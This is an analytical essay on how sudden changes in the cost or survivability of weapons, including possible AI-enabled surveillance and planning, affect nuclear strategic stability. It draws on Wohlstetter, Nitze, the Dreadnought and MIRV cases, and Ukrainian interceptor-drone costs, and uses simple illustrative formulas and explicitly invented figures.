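# Sudden changes in the cost or survivability of military AI, and their effect on strategic stability

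## What strategic stability means and what it rests on

Strategic stability exists when rival states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new weapons in peacetime. The idea took shape in the 1950s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their nuclear arsenals. Stability depends on deterrence. A state deters an attack by convincing the possible attacker that its losses would outweigh its gains. Between nuclear powers, those losses would come mainly from retaliation, so deterrence depends on the second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that can still retaliate after the other side has attacked first. The threat to this force is a counterforce strike, which targets the other side's weapons and command systems rather than its cities.

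Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability concerns the incentive to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability concerns the incentive to build more or better weapons in peacetime. Both improve when neither side could win with a counterforce strike. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) describes the ideal case as one in which the attacked state could always do so much damage in return that starting or even risking a nuclear war would never be rational.

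A state should therefore want its rival's weapons to be safe from attack. Thomas Schelling, the economist most closely associated with the idea, gives an example in his foreword to *Strategic Stability: Contending Interpretations*, a 2013 Strategic Studies Institute volume. Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that the United States was developing invulnerable forces and that he was pleased the Soviets were doing the same. Some wondered why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy. McNamara answered that Soviet leaders could consider attacking only if they thought their own forces were vulnerable to an American first strike.

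### Competing definitions

Governments and scholars have never agreed on what the term means. In a chapter of the same volume, James Acton reports three uses distinguished by Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START treaty talks. The narrowest covers only the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. A broader one means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest means a regional or global order in which states enjoy peaceful relations. American officials mostly use the narrow sense, while Russian officials use the term much more broadly. Many Chinese writers treat balance and symmetry as part of the concept, and therefore doubt that it fits a relationship as unequal as the one between China and the United States. The narrow sense is the most common among nuclear specialists, according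 to New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) notes that this sense closely follows a 1990 joint Soviet-American statement on arms negotiations.

Acton's own definition is narrower still. He considers a crisis stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other side is about to do so. He excludes the case of a state that uses them because it is losing a conventional war, partly because the remedies differ. Better-protected missiles and command links reduce the fear of a disarming strike, whereas reducing a weak state's reliance on nuclear threats calls for narrowing the gap in conventional forces. Efforts to reduce the two dangers can also conflict. Some American strategists want adversaries to worry about a disarming strike because they think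 this deters other kinds of aggression, and using one term for both dangers would obscure their disagreement with their opponents.

Another advantage of Acton's account is that it connects crisis stability to arms-race stability. He treats both as matters of the same fear, which states can act on over different periods. Within minutes or days, a frightened state can fire its weapons or put them on alert. In August 1978, for example, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and dispersed the planes after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. Over months a state can move existing weapons, and over years it can build new ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, learned in early 1962 that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer. Acton thinks this was part of the reason he sent missiles to Cuba and authorised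 a large build-up of long-range forces.

Critics of strategic stability object that wars come from politics and that the balance of forces explains little about them. Albert Wohlstetter, whose work did much to start the discussion, was one of them by 1988, when he and Stephen Prowse rejected the concept because it seemed to assume that countries attack mainly from a mistaken fear of being attacked. Acton replies that its defenders never claimed this, only that it is better if neither side feels pressed to go first when relations are already so bad that nuclear use is a real possibility. The reply seems right, though it limits what anyone can infer from a change in weapons, because vulnerable forces make a bad crisis more dangerous but do not by themselves produce one.

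### Wohlstetter's argument

In the early 1950s Wohlstetter led a study of American bomber bases at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Aircraft were then the only means of delivering atomic weapons. In a crisis the Air Force planned to move its bombers to overseas bases, many of them within Soviet reach, where crews parked the aircraft close together and near the fuel. According to Michael Gerson's chapter in the Strategic Studies Institute volume, the study found that the Air Force could lose between 75 and 85 percent of its B-47 bombers at those bases if the Soviet Union attacked them with 120 atomic bombs, each with a yield of 40 kilotons. By Gerson's figures, the United States had 1,169 atomic weapons in 1953 and the Soviet Union had 120. The American lead of almost ten to one was no protection, because most of the aircraft needed to deliver the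 weapons might be destroyed before takeoff.

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued from this finding that a state must be able to strike second in order to deter, and that matching the enemy's ability to strike first is a different and often useless achievement. He was responding to the common belief that two nuclear-armed states deter each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that aggression would still be madness even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that this assumes the ten bombs would arrive. He estimated that even if the bombers stood at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside the crater, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack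 directed at it.

Wohlstetter then listed what a retaliatory force has to do. It must operate safely in peacetime within a budget the country can afford. It must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must reach enemy territory, penetrate its active defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. A force that fails at any one of these steps does not retaliate. In his comparison, submarines, for example, did well on survival but badly on communication.

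### The retaliation relation

A simple relation captures the central part of this argument:

R = N × s × (1 − i)

Here N is the number of warheads a state owns, s is their survivability, meaning the share expected to remain *usable* after an attack, and i is the share of those usable warheads that the enemy's defences intercept. R is the retaliation that gets through. Deterrence holds as long as R does not fall below D, the amount of retaliation the opponent is unwilling to suffer. A missile that survives intact but never receives its launch order counts as lost, so s can fall even if no missile is hit.

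In an invented example, a state owns 400 warheads, a quarter of them would survive an attack, the enemy has no defences, and 80 arriving warheads are enough to deter. Then R = 400 × 0.25 = 100, which is 20 more than the state needs. If the enemy becomes better at finding the weapons and only a tenth would survive, R drops to 40. Unless the state can restore s, it must double its arsenal to 800 warheads to bring R back to 80.

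| Share surviving (s) | Share intercepted (i) | R from 400 warheads | Warheads needed for R = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 100 | 320 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 80 | 400 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 40 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50 | 640 |

*All numbers are invented for illustration.*

The size of a change in s means little unless we know where the threshold lies. If s falls from 0.25 to 0.21, this state loses 16 of its 100 arriving warheads and deterrence remains intact. A further fall to 0.19 removes only 8 more, but R is then 76, which is below D. The smaller s is, the more warheads the state must add to offset a further drop of the same size. A drop from 0.25 to 0.24 raises the required arsenal by about 13 warheads, while a drop from 0.10 to 0.09 raises it by about 89.

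The relation is a simplification because it treats the three quantities as independent, and they are not. Suppose the enemy has 20 interceptors, each of which stops one warhead. Against 100 surviving warheads they stop a fifth, and R is 80. Against 40 they stop half, and R is 20. A defence that would stop only a small share of a full attack can thus stop a large share of what is left after a counterforce strike, which is why Acton counts missile defences among the things that could make a state fear a first strike. The value of s also changes as N grows. If the state puts its 400 extra warheads on the same few bases, the enemy can destroy them with the same few weapons.

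Buying more warheads can also lead to an arms race, because the rival sees 800 weapons that could be fired first and may build more of its own. In a crisis, a state in the example with s at 0.10 could use all 400 of its warheads if it struck first but only 40 if it waited. Wohlstetter compared the case in which both sides are in this position to a gun duel in a Western, where shooting first is the only reasonable hope of surviving.

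### Cost, and where AI enters

The relation has no term for money, but N depends on it. A state whose survivability has fallen from 0.20 to 0.10 can restore its retaliation within the old budget if the price of a protected warhead halves at the same time. Whether it can keep doing so depends on what the attacker pays. The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender must spend to cancel one dollar of added attack, and above one the attacker gains by spending more. In Wohlstetter's example a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a single missile costing perhaps 16 million might eliminate it if nothing else protected it. After allowing for missiles that fail or miss, he put the ratio at about ten to one or better in the attacker's favour. A country that tried to protect its bombers merely by buying more of them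 would lose that competition. (The American official Paul Nitze later made a comparison of this kind into a test for missile defences.)

Cost estimates were no more reliable than survival estimates. Wohlstetter's colleagues reviewed early claims about missiles and aircraft and found large errors, almost all of them on the optimistic side. The estimated cost of one missile, for example, rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957.

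AI could disturb these estimates in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is that military AI capabilities could change the cost and survivability of other weapons. A military AI capability is an AI system used in war or in preparing for it, together with the computers, data and trained model it needs. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a set of essays on emerging technologies, suggest that AI-enabled surveillance, combined with swarms of autonomous vehicles and very fast munitions, could put even mobile missiles and missile submarines at some additional risk. That would lower s in the relation. Cheaper interceptors would raise i, and cheaper design or production would raise the N that a given budget buys. Trinkunas and Lin add that an attack on nuclear forces would no longer have to be nuclear itself. An attacker might calculate that its victim would hesitate to answer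 conventional strikes with nuclear weapons, even if those strikes had badly damaged the victim's nuclear force.

The cost and survivability of the AI capabilities themselves are a separate question. These capabilities need computers, which an enemy can bomb or cut off from power, and data, which an enemy can corrupt. Unlike a missile silo, the trained model is a file, so its owner can keep copies in many places. If one state's ability to find another's missiles depends on an AI system that the other can blind or disable, the fall in s may last only as long as that system does.

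### What the opponent believes

A state can count N, and s and i are estimates about physical events, but D is a judgement about an opponent's mind. Rovere evidently thought that ten bombs were more than enough. Wohlstetter answered that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered, and that in some plausible circumstances its leaders might be confident of losing considerably fewer in a nuclear war. D also depends on the opponent's preparations. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might destroy half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that the attacker would need about 60 if the city had good blast shelters and perhaps more than a thousand if it had deep rock shelters. Finally, D depends on the opponent's alternatives. Leaders who expect a disastrous defeat, a revolt among their allies or an attack on themselves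 may accept retaliation that would have deterred them in quieter times.

If D in the invented example were 10 instead of 80, the state would still have four times what it needs after survivability fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Two analysts who assume different values of D can therefore agree on every technical detail of a new detection system and still disagree about whether it endangers deterrence. Gavin observes that it was never clear, even among the theory's founders, how hard stability is to achieve.

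Beliefs about s and i matter as much as their true values, since leaders act on the beliefs. In the earlier example, a state has 400 warheads and a true s of 0.25. If the opponent's analysts overrate their new sensors and put s at 0.15, they will expect 60 warheads in reply, fewer than the 80 that would deter them. The opponent may then attack, and 100 warheads will arrive. A less catastrophic error is for a state to believe wrongly that its own s has fallen to 0.10. It will then double its arsenal unnecessarily and alarm its rival. New technology makes such errors more likely, because nobody has much experience with it. Trinkunas and Lin describe how trust in new systems tends to swing between irrational scepticism and overconfidence. There have also been very few real nuclear crises from which an AI system might learn.

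Secrecy makes matters worse because it can hide advances that invalidate strategic calculations. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett wrote in 1956 that it was fairly safe to disregard the possibility that a hidden invention would change the whole military situation. A few pages later, he judged it unlikely that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Two years later, Wohlstetter reported that such warheads were coming, that this had been secret when Blackett wrote, and that it invalidated Blackett's calculations.

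Wohlstetter argued that uncertainty restrains an attacker only when the attacker himself doubts what will survive. He thought that commentators of the period who said no one would dare attack without knowing the outcome had confused the attacker's doubts with the defender's. The defender may not know how many weapons the attacker has or how accurate they are, but this does not restrain the attacker, who knows his own forces and can choose the moment. A defender can, however, work to increase the attacker's doubt about what will survive. Trinkunas and Lin note that even a surveillance network that covers everything can be spoofed, and that an intruder can corrupt the data on which its AI was trained. A mobile missile force might therefore still deter an opponent who could probably find it, as long as his own analysts could not be sure that he would.

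## When a technological change counts as abrupt

A change in military technology is abrupt when it crosses a threshold that matters for deterrence before the other side can respond. For the invented state with 400 warheads, deterrence held when the surviving share fell from 0.25 to 0.21 but failed when it fell further to 0.19. A new sensor that caused the first fall overnight would not count as abrupt, because it would give the rival no new reason to attack. A decline of 0.01 a year, starting from 0.25, would cross the threshold in the sixth year, even though each year's change is small.

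The slow decline leaves the state exposed if the time the state needs to respond, L, is longer than its warning, W. Warning runs from the moment the state recognises the change to the moment the change crosses the threshold. The change is abrupt if L is greater than W, and the state is then exposed for a period of L − W. Suppose the state can restore its force with better-protected missiles that take eight years to design and build. If it recognises the decline as soon as it begins, it has six years of warning and is exposed for two years. If it learned of the sensor programme three years earlier, it has nine years of warning, and the new missiles arrive a year before the threshold is crossed. An analyst therefore needs to find out whether a new technology crosses a threshold, how long the affected state would take to respond, and how early that state can see the change coming.

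The same invention can be abrupt for one force and not for another. Wohlstetter's *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974) recalls that rockets raised the speed of strategic weapons from about 500 to 13,000 miles per hour. American bombers in the 1950s relied on warning of an attack and a quick response, which worked reasonably well against attacking aircraft. But planners soon saw that both sides would probably have rockets in the 1960s. The United States used the time to put its own missiles in submarines and hardened silos, adjusting step by step as it learned what rockets could and could not do.

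Influential early studies assumed that American air defences would not face intercontinental missiles before the late 1960s. National Academies Press' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* recounts how the United States built a nationwide system of interceptor aircraft, anti-aircraft missiles and radars, which intercontinental missiles could readily destroy. The government stopped the build-up in the early 1960s and later dismantled most of the system.

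States can easily overestimate how much warning they have. Wohlstetter examined 51 predictions that two American defence secretaries made about Soviet deployments not yet visibly under way. In 49 cases the Soviet Union eventually deployed more than the middle of the predicted range, and in 42 more than the top. The predictions were too low even though the United States was watching the Soviet Union closely and the weapons were of known types.

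### HMS Dreadnought

HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship that entered service in December 1906, is the standard case of a weapon that made its predecessors obsolete. According to *Dreadnought, HMS* (Abbatiello, 2016), a typical battleship of the time carried four 12-inch guns and various smaller ones, and its piston engines could not run at full speed for long without risking breakdown. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to the same side, and turbines that could drive it continuously at almost 21 knots, while older battleships typically managed 15 to 18. It could therefore outgun any older battleship, and either catch it or escape.

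The threshold in this case was the point at which older ships no longer counted in a line of battle. Britain had the most to lose from crossing it because it had the most older ships. The BBC's *How the Dreadnought sparked the 20th Century's first arms race* states that the ship "reset every navy almost to zero", including the Royal Navy. Contemporaries made the same complaint against Admiral Sir John Fisher, who had pushed the design through as head of the navy.

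How far the ship reset the competition depends on what an old battleship was still worth. Suppose one navy has 40 old battleships and its rival has 20, and an old ship is worth a fraction v of a new one. The larger navy's inherited lead is then 20v new ships. If old ships keep their full value, the rival must build 20 more ships than the leader to draw level. If they are worth a tenth of a new one, it must build two more. By the crude measure of heavy guns firing to one side, four against eight, v would be a half and the lead would be worth ten ships. Dreadnought's speed argues for a lower figure, but "almost to zero" is probably too strong. (The fleet sizes are invented.)

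Rivals needed years to respond. The US Navy laid down its first two ships of the type, South Carolina and Michigan, in December 1906 and did not complete them until early 1910. Yet rivals had plenty of warning. An Italian naval engineer, Vittorio Cuniberti, had publicised the idea of an all-big-gun battleship in 1903, and the British Admiralty knew that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning such ships. Japan laid one down in 1905. According to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, this ship, Satsuma, was meant to have twelve 12-inch guns but received only four, plus twelve 10-inch guns, because Japan was short of barrels. Britain's advantage was that it could build quickly, because Fisher's team used guns and turrets already made for other ships.

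Other navies were moving towards the same design, so the old fleets would have lost much of their value within a few years anyway. Fisher made this happen sooner and ensured that Britain was ahead when it did. A new naval race with Germany began in 1906, and by the outbreak of war in 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers (faster ships with similar guns and thinner armour) to Germany's 17. Abbatiello concludes that Britain never lost its lead. The change was therefore not abrupt by the threshold that mattered most to London, command of the sea, because British yards could replace the lost advantage faster than German yards could exploit the loss.

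The technology did not by itself require a race in battleships. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, argues that Fisher meant the ship to demonstrate new techniques and wanted to build the future navy around submarines and battlecruisers. Fisher thought long-range torpedoes had put battleships within reach of even small navies. His building programme for 1905–06 had one battleship and four armoured cruisers, the type that became the battlecruiser. Arthur Marder, for decades the dominant historian of the subject, saw the ship mainly as an answer to Germany, while Jon Sumida later stressed that Britain could no longer afford to build enough ships of every kind. If Ross and Sumida are right, Fisher was hoping to use innovation to save money. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, whom Wohlstetter cites, thought innovation usually lets a state meet a threat by spending its arms budget differently,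 without raising it. Britain had that option in 1906 and built more battleships instead. So Dreadnought devalued the existing fleets, and the decision to replace them with the same kind of ship sped up the race.

### Missiles with several warheads

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States first deployed them in 1970 on the silo-based Minuteman III missile and in 1971 on the submarine-launched Poseidon. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s.

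The United States wanted to keep its retaliation credible. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence system around Moscow, which threatened to raise i, the intercepted share in the retaliation relation. The United States had planned to confuse such defences with decoys and chaff (strips that reflect radar), but nobody could be sure these would work. In the debates of 1966, McNamara argued that MIRVs were the better answer because a heavy attack with them would undoubtedly overwhelm any defence then feasible. The extra warheads would also cost the attacker much less than the interceptors needed to stop them would cost the defender.

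MIRVs, however, can also attack silos. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and that one warhead destroys a silo with probability 0.8. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who aims at every silo uses all 1,000 missiles, has none left, and can expect 200 of the victim's to survive. If both sides put three warheads on each missile without building any more missiles, the attacker needs only 334 to cover all the silos. The expected number of survivors is still 200, but the attacker keeps 666 missiles, with 1,998 warheads.

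A missile with m warheads, each of which destroys a silo with probability p, destroys m × p silos on average. The attacker destroys more missiles than it uses only if this number is above one, whatever the size of the attack. At p = 0.8, a missile with one warhead destroys 0.8 silos on average, and a missile with three destroys 2.4. At p = 0.3, three warheads would destroy only 0.9, so MIRVs would not give the attacker this advantage. Slow improvement in missile accuracy, which raises p, can therefore move a force past this threshold years after its MIRVs enter service.

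A larger attack gives a different picture:

| Warheads per missile | Warheads aimed at each silo | Missiles the attacker uses | Missiles the attacker keeps | Victim's surviving missiles | Victim's surviving warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 1 | 334 | 666 | 200 | 600 |
| 3 | 2 | 667 | 333 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 8 | 24 |

*Expected results for invented forces of 1,000 missiles on each side, if each warhead succeeds or fails independently.*

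In the attack with one warhead per silo, the victim's retaliation grows from 200 warheads to 600, because the surviving missiles have MIRVs too. Assuming deterrence depends only on how much retaliation gets through, this attack is harder to deter only if the attacker's 666 reserve missiles would make the victim hesitate to retaliate. The attack with two warheads per silo is more serious because it leaves the victim with 120 warheads, fewer than the 200 it would have had before MIRVs, while the attacker still has 333 missiles. An attacker with single-warhead missiles could not attempt it, since it would need 2,000 of them.

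These figures leave out everything outside the silos. Submarines at sea and bombers in the air would survive, and if the victim launched its missiles on warning, the attacker's warheads would hit empty silos. The figures therefore describe a danger to only one part of a nuclear force. That danger also arrived slowly, since about four years passed between McNamara's arguments and the first deployment. Soviet planners could answer with MIRVs of their own, but this gave both sides an advantage in shooting first and did not protect Soviet silos. Restoring survivability meant moving missiles to submarines or mobile launchers, which takes longer than copying a warhead. The rival also had incomplete information about the change, because satellite images show how many silos there are but not how many warheads each missile carries. By the time the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side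 to two defended areas, the original reason for MIRVs had largely gone, but the missiles remained in service.

### Gradual, abrupt and "spiky" gains in AI

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, distinguishes three ways in which AI might improve. Capabilities might rise gradually as developers spend more on computing. They might instead jump, so that a small lead in resources could bring a decisive advantage. The intermediate case is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow fields, as recent models have been in some areas of cybersecurity. The paper draws on interviews with senior figures in national security, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in how governments judge the importance of such systems.

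Pruet and colleagues use "abrupt" in a different sense from the one defined above. They describe how capability responds to resources, whereas a rival has to cope with how capability changes over time. Even if capability rises smoothly with resources, developers can outpace a rival by adding resources quickly enough, and a jump in capability does not harm stability if no threshold lies nearby. Their planning example illustrates such a threshold. Some operations contain a trap, a move that looks attractive until one follows its consequences far enough. If the trap becomes visible only at the twelfth decision, a planning system that improves from looking six decisions ahead to eleven still falls into it, while one that looks twelve ahead does not. An opponent who can see twelve decisions ahead can also set traps that a side limited to eleven cannot recognise.

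Spiky progress may be the hardest of the three to judge from outside. A model could be ordinary at most tasks and still be good enough at one, such as finding flaws in a rival's command software, to cross the threshold that matters. Pruet and colleagues also report that abilities such as mathematics, coding and writing have tended to improve together. If that pattern holds, broad progress gives a rival some warning of narrow breakthroughs, but less warning of how a particular government has used them.

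The paper's main example is undersea sensing. If AI makes research in this field advance ten times faster than it otherwise would by 2030, the decade to 2040 would bring a century of ordinary progress, reaching a level normally expected in 2130. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. By the paper's calculation, before the last of them is first deployed, the science would already be fifty years beyond what planners would expect at the end of that submarine's life.

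The factor of ten is an assumption, chosen to show what such a speed-up over the normal pace of sensing research would mean. It does not measure how quickly the submarine programme could adapt. Designers could use the same AI to make submarines quieter or improve decoys, but they could change less about submarines already built. The timing would therefore still favour the side that builds sensors, if the physics allows sensors good enough to matter. For example, the paper mentions that AI could be used to discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea, but it adds that nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough.

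Experts disagree widely about how much AI will speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive has spoken of compressing the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that AI might slow science down by helping researchers get good predictions out of wrong theories. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger but concede that there are very few measurements and no sound way to extrapolate from them.

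The argument about warning is stronger. Until now, military science has needed many people, heavy investment and long programmes, all of which a rival can watch. If AI systems can make important discoveries inside a small data centre, a rival would lose much of that evidence and see the change only when tests or deployment began. Warning time (W) would then shrink even if the change itself took as long as before.

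### The case for slow adoption

Armed forces take a long time to absorb new technology, so a sudden improvement in AI may not suddenly increase military power. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made this argument to Pruet and colleagues. He said the effect of AI on the military depends mostly on assimilation, and compared offering AI to an organisation that cannot assimilate it to serving a feast to someone with a wired jaw. Some other interviewees also considered adoption the decisive factor. One thought officials already had the information they needed but did not yet deeply believe it.

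Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that gaining an advantage from a new technology depends more on strategy, doctrine and ways of fighting than on leading in the technology itself. Robert Fulton offered the British Admiralty a submarine about a century before Germany showed how effective submarines could be. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, which probably made their army less effective. In a more recent survey, soldiers preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones with identical capabilities.

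Horowitz describes three stages in how users trust a technology. At first, they tend to expect too much. They may then lose faith, often after accidents, and trust the technology too little even as it improves. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. Nuclear forces have a special reason to adopt technology slowly, because commanders want full control over nuclear weapons. Even a good algorithm also needs other equipment. To track missile submarines continuously, for example, a navy would also need better batteries and smaller electronics for a very large number of sensors.

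The Royal Navy before 1914 fits the argument, with one qualification. Ross (2010), in *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution*, judges that it failed as an institution to respond effectively to the technological and strategic shifts of the time. The navy adopted Dreadnought quickly, but as a better version of the battleships it already had, while the submarine and the battlecruiser had much less influence than Admiral Fisher intended.

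Horowitz's own model is a reason not to rely on slowness alone. In the early stage of overconfidence, people trust machines too much, a habit called automation bias. In experiments he cites, people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events the aid failed to flag and followed its advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A military with this bias might believe that its surveillance had made a rival's missiles vulnerable, and take risks in a crisis, long before the surveillance worked. States are also unlikely to be equally cautious. Horowitz expects those least confident in their second-strike forces, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, to be the most tempted by automation.

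The pace of AI in 2026 offers some support to both sides of this dispute. Pruet and colleagues report that the largest models now take more than ten billion times as much computing to train as the largest of 2010 did, an average increase of more than fourfold a year. If growth continued at fourfold a year, the computing used for training would increase about a millionfold during a ten-year weapons programme. Performance on many difficult problems jumped at once when OpenAI announced in autumn 2024 that models could do better by reasoning longer before they answered. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to need about 45 years before it could do mathematical research independently. Less than nine years later, Pruet and colleagues were worried about its growing ability to make advances in mathematics and algorithms that could threaten encryption. Horowitz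 accepts that the risks to nuclear forces would be greater if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume, and the researchers surveyed in 2017 appear to have underestimated the pace of AI.

The best evidence for his side is how little national power has changed so far. The OpenAI paper roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million processors devoted to AI, enough to produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written contain. But the paper finds that nobody has yet used this output to change the foundations of a nation's power. Either the models are not good enough, or organisations have not learned how to use them, just as factory owners at first used electric motors only to replace a central steam engine. Measurements of what AI models can do are therefore a poor guide to how soon an armed force will gain a new capability.

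Slow adoption also delays the side that has to respond, which people who find it reassuring tend to overlook. Suppose one state needs ten years to turn a new AI capability into a working force, and its rival needs ten years to field a counter. If the rival learns of the capability at the start, both finish together and the rival is never exposed. If it notices only when deployment begins, two years before the force is ready, it is exposed for eight years. Slow adoption is therefore reassuring only if the rival can see it happening, and the exposure lasts longer if the innovator moves faster than the rival. Adoption is likely to be fastest for capabilities that run on computers a state already owns, such as attacks on enemy networks or better operational planning, and slowest for sensors that a navy has to build and spread across an ocean.

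## Changes in cost: attack and defence at the margin

A fall in a weapon's price matters for deterrence when it changes which side gains by spending more. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, made this a test for missile defence in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. Researchers in Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) were then looking for ways to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Nitze said any defence they produced must be effective, survivable and cost-effective at the margin.

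An ineffective defence costs money and leaves the opponent's retaliation almost intact. A vulnerable one weakens crisis stability, because an opponent who can destroy it has a reason to do so early. *Time* reported in 1985 that Nitze thought such defences would be "tempting targets". The cost requirement serves arms-race stability in peacetime. Costlow recounts in *A Curious Criterion* (2022) that Nitze wanted extra defence to be so cheap that the other side would have no incentive to add missiles to overcome it. A defence that failed this requirement could set off a build-up of missiles and countermeasures.

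A formula for the cost-exchange ratio, E, makes the cost requirement precise:

E = (n × c + h) / a

Here c is the price of one interceptor, n is the number of interceptors the defender uses up for each attacking weapon destroyed, h is the running cost of dealing with one more attacking weapon, and a is what that weapon cost the attacker. A defence meets Nitze's requirement if E is below one. Radars the defender already owns and money already spent on research do not count, because the comparison concerns the next missile and not the whole system.

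American officials had expected missile defence to fail this cost comparison since at least 1966, when McNamara made his case for MIRVs. SDI had no firm prices in 1985 because its weapons did not yet exist. Nitze wrote in his memoir that American technology could not then meet his cost requirement, but that an unexpected breakthrough was possible and the prospect of one gave the United States leverage in negotiations. Some colleagues suspected that he meant to trade SDI away. According to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he wanted a deal that would lead to a gradual shift from offensive to defensive weapons.

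Soviet officials were already threatening the response that Nitze feared. A week after Nitze's speech, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam dictated a note, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, saying that the Soviets were doing everything they could to argue that SDI would force them to build more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

### Costlow's objection

Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy and a former Pentagon official, objects to rejecting an effective and survivable defence solely because it fails the cost requirement. He argues that no other major weapon is held to this standard. The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford cost about $13 billion, and Russia or China could surely sink it with something far cheaper, yet the United States keeps investing in carriers. He adds that the requirement assumes the opponent knows the true cost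 ratio and is willing and able to spend what it takes to beat the defence. It also assumes the opponent does not believe he can beat it already, but senior Russian officials say that they can.

His main argument is that cost comparisons should account for the value of what is at stake. If the United States intercepted ten North Korean warheads on their way to its cities, no sensible person would object that the interceptors had cost more than the warheads. A defence that could stop 200 missiles might also be worth having even if it cost more than the missiles, because an attacker who sent more than 200 would risk an American response to what looked like the start of a full first strike.

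Nitze cared about cost because a missile defence may threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, which gives a rival that relies on its second-strike force a strong reason to respond. The comparison with carriers misses this, because a carrier that a cheap missile can sink is a problem for its owner but does not threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prices programmes for the US Congress, considered how rivals might respond when it costed a national missile defence in May 2026. In the passages quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, it found that Russia or China could overwhelm the defence with their present forces but might still add missiles to be sure of keeping that ability. The value of American cities helps Washington decide what a defence is worth, but it does not raise the cost of those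 extra missiles for Moscow or Beijing.

Costlow's argument is stronger when the opponent is much poorer than the defender. A defender can keep up as long as E is smaller than the defender's budget divided by the attacker's. If an interceptor costs five times as much as the missile it stops, a state with fifty times the attacker's budget can still afford to compete. This condition fits the United States and North Korea much better than the United States and Russia.

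### Drones over Ukraine

In its war on Ukraine, Russia attacks cities with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that explodes on its target. Military Times cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that a Shahed costs Russia as little as $35,000 to make. A Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million. At those prices, a defender who fires one Patriot at one Shahed spends about $85 for every dollar Russia spent on the drone.

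In 2025 Ukraine began buying interceptor drones in bulk. These small aircraft cost $3,000 to $5,000 each and chase a Shahed, then ram it or explode beside it. According to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, they flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones. At about 4.2 sorties per kill, each kill cost roughly $13,000 to $21,000 if every sortie used up an interceptor.

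President Zelenskyy has claimed an average success rate of over 60 percent, which would mean that each kill takes no more than about 1.7 interceptors and costs $5,000 to $8,300. The February figures imply a rate of 24 percent per sortie. Both rates could be correct if many interceptors returned to fly again without reaching a target, and if Zelenskyy's rate counts only those that attacked one. The real cost per kill would then lie between the two estimates.

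| Defence against a $35,000 Shahed | Interceptors used per Shahed | Cost per Shahed destroyed | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 1 | over $3,000,000 | about 85 |
| Interceptor drone, 60% success | 1.7 | $5,000–8,300 | 0.14–0.24 |
| Interceptor drone, February 2026 | 4.2 | $13,000–21,000 | 0.36–0.60 |
| The same, if a third of targets are decoys | 6.3 | $19,000–32,000 | 0.54–0.90 |

*Running costs left out. The Patriot row assumes that one missile is enough, and the February rows assume that no interceptor returns.*

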